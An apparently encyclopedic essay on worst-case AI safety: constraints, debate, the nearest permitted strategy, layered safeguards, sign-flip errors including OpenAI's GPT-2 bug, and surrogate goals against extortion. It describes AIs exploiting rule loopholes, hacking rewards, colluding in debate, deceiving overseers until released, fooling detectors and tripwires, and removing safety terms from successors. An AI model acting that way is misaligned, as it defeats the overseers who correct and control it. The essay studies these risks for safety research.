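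He also imagined three teams of AIs arguing before a human judge. Team A presents a plan, and Team B tries to convince the judge that it is flawed. Team C argues only that carrying out the plan would be an s-risk, so this danger gets attention even when the plan has more obvious faults. However, if designers reward Team C only for convincing the judge, it will claim that every plan is an s-risk. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, add that AIs in a debate may collude, and that their arguments may become too difficult for a human to judge. A dispute about whether an unfamiliar program can suffer might be too difficult even now.

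### The nearest permitted strategy

People who work on alignment have a general objection to such constraints. If an AI's favourite plan is forbidden, its next choice will often be a very similar plan that the constraint just fails to cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. When it plans to give people heroin, its programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't penalised, then to paying humans to administer heroin. Each new penalty works until the AI becomes clever enough to think of something else. Eventually nobody can edit its goals any more, and it plans to alter people's brains directly.

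The problem arises when an AI searches for whatever best achieves its goal in a world too complicated for designers to list every bad option. A rule against playing in the centre of a noughts-and-crosses board has no loophole, because anyone can check all nine squares. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that an AI could treat rules as examples and learn the general idea behind them. For example, given rules against breaking white, blue and red vases, it might work out that it shouldn't break any vases.

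In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated systems of rules, including patent law and airline ticketing, and added a new rule against each loophole that a model exploited. With penalties up to 20 times larger in the scoring, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed. In longer runs, it was still finding new ones after 100 rounds of training.

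Baumann accepted that constraints are a poor route to alignment, because an AI may turn to the nearest strategy they permit. But he hoped that this strategy would carry a lower risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk), even if it was no closer to what people want. Someone who wants only to prevent such suffering needs to steer the AI away from the worst plans, and may not care much which other plan it adopts.

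Suppose an AI would simulate a trillion people in full detail to predict how alien civilisations behave, but a rule limits how detailed its simulations can be. The nearest permitted strategy is a coarser model of populations, climates and economies, which probably contains far fewer minds or none. The AI would be no more aligned and might still kill everyone on Earth, but the rule would prevent most of the suffering.

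If a rule forbids creating workers that struggle against their treatment, the nearest permitted strategy is to create workers that suffer just as much but can't struggle, as in Tomasik's objection. A ban on simulating human-sized brains might even make things worse if the AI switched to cow-sized ones, because Tomasik roughly estimates that the same computing power could run 28 times as many.

The argument therefore works best for rules that limit something minds need in order to suffer, such as detailed computation, and fails for rules that target only a visible sign of suffering. Constraints can also create bad behaviour that would not have occurred otherwise. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, as intended, and then put it back because the penalty treated its removal as a side effect.

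Arbital instead recommends giving the AI a list of approved strategies and forbidding everything else. For s-risks, the list might allow only simple machines that almost certainly can't feel anything. That would be safer than trying to list every kind of mind that might suffer, but it would stop the AI from inventing most of what people would want from it.

### Combining several safeguards

Baumann hoped that if designers combined many unreliable measures, at least one would work. Hospitals keep backup generators for the same reason. Suppose an AI has a penalty, a detector, an approval rule, a tripwire and a Team C, and each fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability

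0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 50 per cent, and the last four safeguards add nothing.

A small shared flaw removes most of the benefit of using several safeguards. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats all five at once. If each safeguard fails half the time overall, and the remaining failures are independent, all five fail together about 21 per cent of the time. Adding more safeguards with the same flaw cannot bring this below 20 per cent.

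Dung and Mai examined how often safety methods share weaknesses. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into the way companies already train language models, but all three were vulnerable to the same five conditions. Some less common combinations of techniques did better. The analysis was exploratory, based on argument rather than experiments, and didn't cover Baumann's measures.

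Still, his measures seem more likely to fail together than independently. The penalty, the detector, the approval rule and Team C all rely on some account of what can suffer, and if that account leaves out a kind of digital mind, all four may miss it. An AI clever enough to recognise a tripwire may also be able to mislead a detector or a human judge.

Studies of ordinary software suggest the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also reports a newer study, not yet peer-reviewed, of code written by twelve AI models. In that study, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

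Layers of protection help more when they block different routes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), researchers protected a set of test environments against cheating by AI agents. The best single measure cut cheating by 41.5 per cent, while all the measures together cut it by 87.7 per cent, from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls layered protection a core principle of risk management, but finds that attempts to get around AI companies' safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

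For Baumann's purposes, a limit on the AI's total computing power might therefore add more protection than a second suffering detector. The limit could also fail, for example if the AI gained access to other people's computers, but not merely because its designers had the wrong theory of suffering.

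## Keeping an AI's goal far from the worst possible goals

Even without loopholes, a penalty for suffering is dangerous if a programming error reverses the sign of the AI's goal. An AI that maximises G − λS, the penalised goal on Baumann's list, tries to avoid suffering S. With the sign reversed, it maximises λS − G and fills its territory with as much suffering as it can. An AI whose goal did not include suffering could not fail in this way.

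Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this kind of worry into a design principle in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article he last updated in December 2017. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome. Distance here means how much would have to change to turn one design into another, so two designs are close if a single wrong character in the code would do it.

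### One sign away

Suppose programmers could write down V, a complete and exact utility function for everything humanity values. V would assign high numbers to flourishing worlds and very low numbers to worlds of torment, so it would have to specify torment accurately. An AI that maximised −V would use that same specification to pursue torment. Computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit, so in a badly designed system, one cosmic ray hitting that bit could turn V into −V.

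V, a full description of human values, can also lead to harm when the AI works as intended. Unless the AI is immune to threats, someone could extort it by finding the outcome that scores lowest under V and threatening to bring it about.

Yudkowsky thought it would be hopeless to apply the same principle to ordinary extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, he argued, because removing its internal limits would be enough to make it destructive. People accept this kind of closeness elsewhere. For example, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. But he argued that most simple goals would kill everyone, while a fate worse than death requires an AI that specifically picks out terrible outcomes. Far fewer goals do this, so designers can stay well away from them, and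 the stakes make even a tiny reduction in the risk worthwhile.

Gloor and Tomasik would dispute part of this. A paperclip maximizer that runs suffering workers and painful simulations might produce an outcome worse than extinction even if its goal doesn't specify anything terrible. Yudkowsky's principle addresses suffering that an AI aims at, or that others threaten it with, but does little to prevent suffering that arises as a by-product.

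### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

One apparent solution is to keep V but add a harmless outcome that the AI considers even worse than torment:

U = V + W

In Yudkowsky's example, W gives the lowest possible value to a piece of paper bearing a particular enormous number. The number is 17 more than a standard code computed from the word "Nopenopenope", so nobody would write it by chance. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with these sheets. Everyone still dies, but the result is no worse than a universe full of paperclips.

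In this invented example, the AI has 100 units of matter to use. Each unit adds 1 point to V if it supports happy lives and subtracts 10 if it supports tormented minds. Each unit of forbidden paper subtracts 1,000 points from W.

| Use of all 100 units | V | W | U = V + W | −V | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tormented minds | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
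| Forbidden paper | 0 | −100,000 | −100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

An AI that maximises U creates happy lives, while one that maximises −V creates tormented minds. An AI that maximises −U makes only paper and uses no matter to lower V, because moving a single unit of matter from paper to torment would lower its score by 990 points.

W has to keep falling as the number of sheets grows. If only the first sheet lowered W, the reversed AI would print one sheet and then use the rest of its matter for torment.

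Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail anyway, because U is not reflectively consistent: an AI with this goal would not choose to keep it. The AI can work out that nobody would ever make these sheets if its own utility function didn't mention them. Suppose it is designing a successor and expects a 1 in 1,000 chance that the successor's sign will flip. If the successor keeps W, the expected value of U is

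0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 100,000 = −0.1

If the successor has only V, a flipped sign leads to torment instead of paper:

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9

The AI uses its present function, U, for both calculations, so it leaves W out of the successor. It prefers to risk torment because the designers added W to make torment less bad than the alternative.

Yudkowsky also suggested a way to fix this patch, which is to have W penalize something that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the universe, such as an oddly shaped crystal forming on a dead moon. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because without it nobody would prevent the crystals. Designers would have to weight W so that the AI spends a little effort on prevention without neglecting V.

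This balance is hard to get right. Suppose preventing the crystals takes one of the 100 units of matter, and the other figures stay the same. The AI then keeps W only if the crystals would otherwise lower U by more than about 100 points, which is as much as all the happy lives are worth. Even then, the AI might build simple machines to destroy crystals and delete W from its successor anyway. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann used the decoy for a different purpose and did not consider reflective consistency an insurmountable problem.

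### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky preferred that early AIs be "Task AGIs", general AIs built for limited jobs, rather than AIs given a full account of human values. A Task AGI avoids affecting the world except in ways its operators have approved. If its job is to build a bridge, it avoids both torturing the neighbours and repainting their houses, because neither effect is approved, and it doesn't have to know which is worse. If an error reverses its goal, it may do enormous damage, but the goal doesn't describe anything worse than death for it to aim at.

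Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion for AIs that learn from examples labelled by people. The labellers would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". They would treat lesser harms as consequences for the AI to notice and describe to its operators. An AI with a reversed goal would then score equally well by killing people or tormenting them, and killing them would probably take less work. He warned that some simple errors might still lead such an AI to V, but thought the shared label would move the design much further from the worst outcomes.

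Using the same label for death and worse outcomes has a disadvantage even when the AI works perfectly. In a comment on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a reader pointed out that an AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference, and that it would not grant a severely ill person's plea for death.

People with suffering-focused views have particular reason to worry about this. A Task AGI might cause little suffering as long as its limits hold, because it doesn't settle space or create billions of workers. If the limits fail but the goal isn't reversed, nothing in that goal would favor workers that can't suffer. Designers therefore have to decide whether they fear a reversed goal more than one that is indifferent to suffering.

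Another reader of the Arbital article doubted that a machine could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they hate. To find out whether someone values not being in pain, the machine has to compare that state with being in pain. Coarse labels make such comparisons less detailed, but the most common way of training language models on human preferences still relies on comparisons.

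### A function that is safe in both directions

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, asked whether any utility function gives good outcomes when an AI maximises it and no bad ones when an AI minimises it. The forbidden paper meets only part of this condition, because its minimum is a dead universe. Stuart Armstrong's answer, which Baumann quotes, has an excellent outcome at each end. Let B1 and B2 be two different wonderful worlds:

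U(B1) = 1

U(B2) = −1

U = 0 for everything else

An AI that maximises the utility function U makes B1, and one with the sign of U reversed makes B2. If B1 is a paradise by the sea and B2 is a paradise in the mountains, a sign error still produces a paradise. An extorter would also gain little by studying U, since the worst outcome they could threaten the AI with is B2.

Armstrong's answer depends on an assumption about which "probabilistic combinations of worlds" an AI can create. A plan's expected score is the probability of B1 minus the probability of B2. All other worlds count as 0, whether they are slightly worse than B1 or full of torment. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of B1 and a 10 per cent chance of a world full of torment. A safer plan has an 89 per cent chance of B1 and an 11 per cent chance of a world almost as good. The AI chooses the first plan because it scores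 0.90 and the second scores 0.89. If the AI can't reach B1 or B2, it has no preference between a world almost as good as B1 and one full of torment.

The function is therefore safe only if the AI can almost certainly bring about B1 or B2, or if its most promising plans happen to be harmless when they fail. Someone also has to describe two very good worlds to the AI without mistakes, which is at least as hard as the original alignment problem.

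### A real sign error

Two years after Yudkowsky's article, researchers at OpenAI reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) that they had accidentally reversed a goal. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four possible continuations each time, and the team used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any continuation a score r.

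Training GPT-2 on r alone could produce gibberish that happens to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would usually make a model incoherent, because it also rewards drift. But the same bug flipped the sign of the drift penalty too, so in effect the penalty still worked and only the human preferences were reversed. The table illustrates this with invented scores, where d is log(π/ρ) and β is 0.1.

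| Continuation | r | d | Intended: r − 0.1d | All of R reversed: −r + 0.1d | With the bug: −r − 0.1d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 100 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The team had told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive material as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the training.

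Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. It supports Yudkowsky's worry in two ways. Competent programmers made an ordinary mistake, and the reversed version was so effective because the reward model had detailed information about what people disliked. A reward model with no information about explicit text could not have led GPT-2 to produce it so reliably.

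The output was "maximally bad" only by the standard of those instructions, though, and nobody was in danger. GPT-2 had no plans, no power and no way of resisting correction, and anyone who had read a few samples during the night would have noticed the problem. A reversed preference for happy stories might have led to stories of grief or cruelty, but the instructions rated explicit text lowest, so the model produced that instead. The forbidden paper is supposed to work in roughly the same way, although nobody had designed the rule about explicit text as a decoy.

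### Tomasik's use of the principle

Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, used Yudkowsky's cosmic ray as his simplest example of a near miss, which he called SignFlip. He hoped the example was unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the utility function and compare results. He worried slightly more about human slips. In his example, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told colleagues in 2016 that a fraudulent email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

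For people who want to reduce suffering, Tomasik thought, a sign error has an especially unfavourable balance of gains and losses. Someone who wants more paperclips has little to fear from one, because most futures contain hardly any paperclips to lose. Suffering is also rare compared with how much could exist, but here the aim is to have less of it. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the greatest possible amount of suffering, M. An AI that cares about suffering can prevent at most M/1,000,000, while a reversed one creates M. If p is the probability of a reversal, giving the AI this concern does more harm than good when

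p × M > M / 1,000,000

or when p is greater than one in a million.

Tomasik called this calculation simplistic. It assumes that a reversed AI would otherwise have caused no extra suffering, but any goal that counts suffering as bad can go wrong in the same way. He noted that classical utilitarianism and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, have the same worst outcome. A goal that counted only happiness would be safer against sign errors, since its worst outcome is a universe without happiness. But an AI with this goal would try to fill space with happy minds, and might make slight errors in designing them.

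Tomasik suspected that concern for suffering is quite valuable among people who research these problems, but he was less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI. He was also uncertain about alignment research as a whole. Without such research, the risk of a near miss is close to zero, because nobody is aiming at human values. The risk rises to a peak as research improves, then falls to zero if the research is perfect. Since nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on, he recommended research on avoiding near misses, including on Yudkowsky's principle, over just doing more or less alignment work.

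### Guesses about the probability

The bug at OpenAI prompted a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, in which one sceptical commenter gave a figure close to Tomasik's threshold. The commenter estimated a chance of under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The commenter thought the AI would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened many times in their own work, and that people would switch it off if it did learn. They avoided a lower figure mainly out of caution about very small probabilities.

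A more worried participant first put the risk at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the sceptic's argument. This participant reasoned that the error had already happened once at a major AI company, and that greater care in future might reduce the risk only tenfold. Preventing it seemed easy, since an extra hour checking the code might have been enough. The sceptic expected similar bugs to recur with little effect on the world, and thought that lecturing engineers about them might do more harm than good by making concerns about AI risk look crazy.

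Both figures are personal guesses, and the sceptic's is for a catastrophe that kills everyone, not one that creates as much suffering as possible. Still, one is just below Tomasik's threshold of one in a million and the other is more than 30 times above it, so his calculation can settle little.

The danger of a reversed goal depends largely on whether the AI is already capable when it gets that goal. If it learns its skills and its goal together, it will behave badly while it is still too weak to hide the fact. Another participant asked whether it might pretend to be friendly until people released it, and was told that deception takes time to learn. The sceptic conceded that the bug could be dangerous if developers inserted a goal into an AI that already knew a great deal and the AI then followed it literally, but seriously doubted that AI would develop this way.

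Language models fit neither description well. They learn a lot from text before anyone trains them on human preferences, so a reversed reward would affect a model that is already quite capable. But this later training changes behaviour gradually instead of inserting a goal, so someone who checks the model's answers should be able to see a simple sign error early on.

### The cost of keeping AIs ignorant of people

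Around the time of the OpenAI experiments, Kumar and Garrabrant gave a more general version of the argument. Builders may end up with a slightly different AI from the one they intended, so every design close to the intended one should be safe. If a bug turned an AI meant for one limited task into one that pursued some objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles, in case its sign was also wrong. They argued that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so an AI without it is less likely to produce them.

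They acknowledged that keeping an AI ignorant of people would give up a lot. Such an AI might prove theorems or arrange atoms with great precision, but it isn't obvious how anyone would use these abilities to bring about a good future. Many useful tasks involve people. A mass transit system, for example, has to suit its passengers. Even puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Leaving people out also makes it harder to tell an AI what to do, since explicit instructions usually omit things that people care about. And for some tasks, modelling human thought may be the best way to perform well.

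Companies have mostly chosen the useful option. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the same post that described the sign error, called language key to "extracting information about human values". Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of torture, despair and cruelty, so they can no longer have Yudkowsky's preferred safeguard, which was for an AI to lack the information needed to identify fates worse than death.

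Developers could still apply a weaker version to the reward model. Baumann mentions a proposal by Armstrong to limit the size of threats by cutting off a utility function below a certain level. If every reward score below −1 likewise counted as −1, the dull and the obscene continuations at the bottom of the scale would earn a reversed GPT-2 the same reward, and the drift penalty would favour whichever was closer to ordinary writing. The disadvantage, which the reader on Arbital noticed, is that during normal training the reward would penalise the most harmful answers no more than merely poor ones.

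A floor on the reward also leaves the model's knowledge in place, and training can sometimes bring out bad behaviour without any sign error, as in the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned what people consider bad can shift towards many kinds of bad behaviour at once. The models in that experiment misbehaved inconsistently, which is far from pursuing the reverse of human values. Still, checking the training software for sign errors would not have prevented their misbehaviour. It would not prevent extortion either, because in that case the AI's goal has the right sign and someone else uses its content to make threats.

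## Redirecting threats to a goal that does not matter

An AI that has learned human values in detail is easy to extort. Baumann imagined an AI that infers human preferences and controls important resources. A rival AI might threaten to violate those preferences in whatever way would be most effective, such as by killing people. If the first AI cared strongly about suffering, the rival might threaten to simulate vast numbers of suffering minds.

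A threat causes this harm only when the target refuses to give in and the threatener carries it out anyway, perhaps to keep a reputation for following through. Agents that judged each other's resolve perfectly would seldom reach that point, but real agents may misjudge. If the threatener controls the resources of many stars, one misjudgement could be enough for an s-risk.

A surrogate goal gives the threatener something harmless to target instead. Baumann wrote that Oesterheld first suggested the idea to him in conversation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the name in a 2017 post on his website, which he later cross-posted to the institute's blog.

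### Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. Alice decides to change her goals. She now also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If U is her original utility function and V is the part about the sphere, her new one is

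U′ = U + V

Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice finds this as terrible as death, so she pays as often as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a platinum sphere and Alice is still alive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice responds to a threat by paying 10 with probability 0.6. Otherwise she refuses, and Bob then carries out the threat half the time, which does 100 units of harm. Her expected loss per threat is

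0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 26

With a perfect surrogate goal, the harm of 100 falls to 0 when measured by Alice's original values, and the expected loss falls to 6. Alice still makes the payments, and Bob may become more powerful by collecting them. Baumann accepted this limit and noted that Alice could combine a surrogate goal with any other defence against extortion.

If Alice knew that Bob would carry out half of his threats, she would always pay, since 10 is less than half of 100. So when she refuses, she must be either misjudging him or following a policy of standing firm. A surrogate goal makes both much less dangerous.

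Humans can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann thought the method was more realistic for AI. He mentioned, as a possible human parallel, that people who react strongly to flag burning may be treating the flag as a stand-in for their country's success, though probably not by conscious choice.

Baumann counted surrogate goals as worst-case AI safety but not as a fail-safe measure, because an aligned AI that faces extortion has not failed. He suggested in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that it was about equally important to stop the AI from extorting others, which a surrogate goal does not do.

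### What can go wrong

The sphere is so specific because Alice shouldn't waste effort preventing spheres when nobody is threatening her. Baumann suggested adding a temperature or an irregular shape to make it rarer still. If Alice had chosen to prevent rain instead, she would constantly spend effort on it, even without threats. In the numerical example, a perfect surrogate goal saves 20 units per threat, so a surrogate goal that wastes more than 20 units of effort per threat is worse than none.

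A surrogate goal also works only if Bob has nothing to gain from threatening both goals. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both that goal and her survival. Even with an unrelated goal, Bob might threaten to kill her and make the sphere, because a bigger threat is more likely to work. He might do this even if Alice cares more about the sphere than about her life. If Bob always threatens both and Alice responds as before, her expected loss is back to 26. Baumann therefore preferred a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one where a larger sphere is worse. Bob could then make a bigger threat by using more platinum instead of adding a death threat.

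The scheme depends on what Bob believes about Alice's goals. If one threatener in four doesn't believe her and threatens her life instead, her expected loss is 6 + 0.25 × 20 = 11. She could pretend to care about spheres, but Bob might realize she is pretending. If she has changed her goals and Bob thinks it's a trick, she is no worse off than before, because she still cares about her life and responds to threats against it.

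Once Alice has the new goal, however, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of it could threaten to make spheres. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier for her to announce the change before making it. Advanced AIs might avoid the problem by running faithful simulations of one another, or their designers could include a surrogate goal from the start.

The surrogate goal should also leave threats about as attractive as they were before. Because making a sphere is legal, unlike murder, Alice's new goal might encourage more people to threaten her. If every threat is deflected to the new goal, she is still better off unless threats become more than about 4.3 times as frequent (26 ÷ 6), though this calculation ignores what the threateners do with the money.

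If spheres are harder to make than death threats are to carry out, Bob loses from Alice's change of goal and may want to punish people who make such changes. He would direct the punishment at Alice's life, because that is all she cares about while she is deciding. Baumann called the ideal surrogate goal "threatener-neutral", but this neutrality is hard to maintain because new mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, or other uses could consume all the platinum. He suggested a rule that picks a suitable surrogate goal for each set of circumstances.

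When there are many agents, they also have to coordinate their choices. Suppose Alice's relatives want her to live, and each chooses a different sphere. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make one sphere puts pressure on only one of them, so Bob may still prefer to threaten Alice's life. But if people with different interests all choose the same sphere, some will lose money to threats that would otherwise have targeted others.

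Baumann's answer was to assign surrogate goals so that people with similar original goals get similar surrogate goals. But the choice of goal is arbitrary, so people who can't communicate have little chance of choosing goals that match. Some might also depart from the scheme on purpose, for instance by choosing a rare surrogate goal, hoping to attract fewer threats.

### A goal that only threats activate

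Baumann thought it more elegant for the surrogate goal to stay dormant until someone makes a threat. Alice would then mind a platinum sphere only if someone made it as the result of a threat, so she would have no reason to interfere with a jeweller who had one in the window.

A dormant goal could even concern something that Alice would normally welcome. For example, she might treat the building of a children's hospital as a disaster, but only when someone builds it to carry out a threat. If Bob carried out the threat, he would do some good. Baumann considered this variant "particularly brittle". Without a reliable trigger, Alice would try to stop every children's hospital from being built.

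The agent therefore has to tell threats from trade, which Baumann thought quite difficult. "Pay me or I'll burn down your factory" is a threat, while "pay me or I'll stop delivering steel" is usually a negotiation, although refusing would hurt the factory owner in both cases. One test is whether the owner would be better off if he had never met the person making the demand. By that test, the steel supplier's demand looks more like a threat if the supplier first bought up every rival and then raised the price, because without this supplier the owner could have bought steel elsewhere.

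If the AI mistakes a threat against its surrogate goal for an ordinary offer, the threatener learns to target the original goal. The AI may also give up resources to prevent something harmless if it mistakes an offer for a threat. Baumann suggested that training machine learning systems to detect threats might be a critical problem for worst-case AI safety.

### Whether an agent would keep a surrogate goal

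Yudkowsky's objection to his own decoy, that an AI would choose not to keep it, also applies to Alice. Once she dreads the sphere as much as death, her expected loss per threat is 26 again by her new values. The reasoning that led her to adopt the sphere would now lead her to replace it with something else, such as a gold cube, and later to replace the cube. Each replacement is harmless by her original values, since she never cared about spheres or cubes. But if her goals keep changing, Bob can't tell what to threaten and may go back to threatening her life.

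Baumann suggested that Alice could commit herself to keeping the sphere goal, for example by caring about her present utility function for its own sake. He admitted that it was unclear how to build this commitment, because making change impossible might also prevent useful changes. A commenter on his post raised the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. An AI barred from editing its surrogate goal might instead change how it makes decisions to resist extortion. It might even destroy itself if it feared the spheres enough.

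His other answer was updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best act at each moment. Such an agent wouldn't need V in its utility function, so it would have no extra goal to delete. Paying Bob 10 to prevent a harmless sphere looks foolish by its original values, but the agent would do so as often as it would pay in response to a death threat, because that policy gives Bob no reason to make death threats.

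The second answer is stronger because it removes the conflict between old and new values instead of forbidding the agent to act on it. But it requires much more than an extra line in a utility function. Designers would have to build an agent that keeps to its policy even when a single act looks foolish, and threateners would have to know this. An agent that chooses the best policy might also decide to refuse every threat instead of choosing Baumann's policy.

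### Baumann's later doubts

In a follow-up post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann noted that two of his requirements conflict. People usually infer what others value from what they do. Bob can tell that Alice values her life because she sees doctors and avoids dangerous roads. But if her surrogate goal of preventing spheres never interferes with her other goals, she never acts on it, and Bob has no such evidence that she cares about it. She could spend money on preventing spheres to convince him, but then the surrogate goal would interfere with her other goals. AIs whose goals anyone can inspect would avoid this conflict.

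People also judge each other as members of a group. An attacker in a fight assumes that a punch in the face will hurt because it hurts everyone, and won't believe someone who claims to mind a light tap on the chest even more. A large part of the population might therefore have to adopt the new goal together. A punch can also knock the victim out and end the fight, which a tap can't do. Threats against an AI may have similar side effects that are hard to reproduce with a surrogate goal.

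Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled a threatener who knows better than the target how costly each threat would be to carry out. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S the payoff for the surrogate goal. The threatener chooses the surrogate goal if θ_S is higher. The target's expected benefit from having a surrogate goal is then

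p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O)

where p is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat and T is the harm it does to the original goal. But a threat that is cheaper to carry out also strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. The target's expected loss from this is

α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average for the original goal is 0, and the target can choose μ, the average for the surrogate goal. The table applies his formulas to four values of μ, with α equal to 1.

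| μ | Threats deflected | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Without private information, a tiny concession would be enough to deflect every threat, but with it, deflecting more threats always weakens the target's position. With the earlier figures for Alice (p = 0.2 and T = 100), raising μ from 0 to 2 is worthwhile because it prevents another 8.4 units of expected harm for a bargaining loss of about 0.74. If Bob carried out only 1 per cent of his threats, the same change would prevent just 0.42 units and would not be worthwhile. Baumann concluded that a surrogate goal might not be worth using in some cases, but plausibly would be when T is very large, as in the cases that worried him most.

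A threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate goal. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) considered a threatener who gains 1 − 1/x from threatening a goal with vulnerability x, and so loses heavily if the target is unresponsive. Suppose the original goal is known to have a vulnerability of 2, which gives a gain of 0.5, while the surrogate goal is equally likely to have a vulnerability of 0.4 or 10. The surrogate goal's average vulnerability is more than twice as high, but the average gain from threatening it is −0.3, so the threatener still does better by threatening the original goal.

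To deflect this threatener, the target would have to make the surrogate goal much more vulnerable, which would severely weaken its bargaining power. Uncertainty can also help, because a threatener who likes gambles may prefer the uncertain target. Baumann did not know whether deflecting threats would strongly conflict with keeping bargaining power in real situations.

### Safe Pareto improvements

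In his research agenda on cooperation and conflict, Clifton asked why powerful AIs might end up in conflict when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One section discusses surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk still says the agenda influences its priorities, especially its work on a generalisation of surrogate goals.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed that generalisation. It considered people who leave a decision to human or artificial representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave each of those people at least as well off as under the default instructions. "Safe" means that nobody has to estimate how the representatives would have played.

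In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert or give way, and it can send either an army or only the country's leader. An army always beats an unarmed rival, so by default both commissions send armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each country.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only leaders but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. In each pair below, the first number is for the first country.

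| First commission | Second commission | Value in the instructions | Real value to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Demands | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demands | Gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Gives way | Demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Gives way | Gives way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make demands just as often, but a clash no longer leads to war. In one equilibrium of the original game, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in 1 case in 16 and each country has an expected payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that payoff to 1. They would also help if the risk of war were different, so the countries don't need to know the risk. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed leader.

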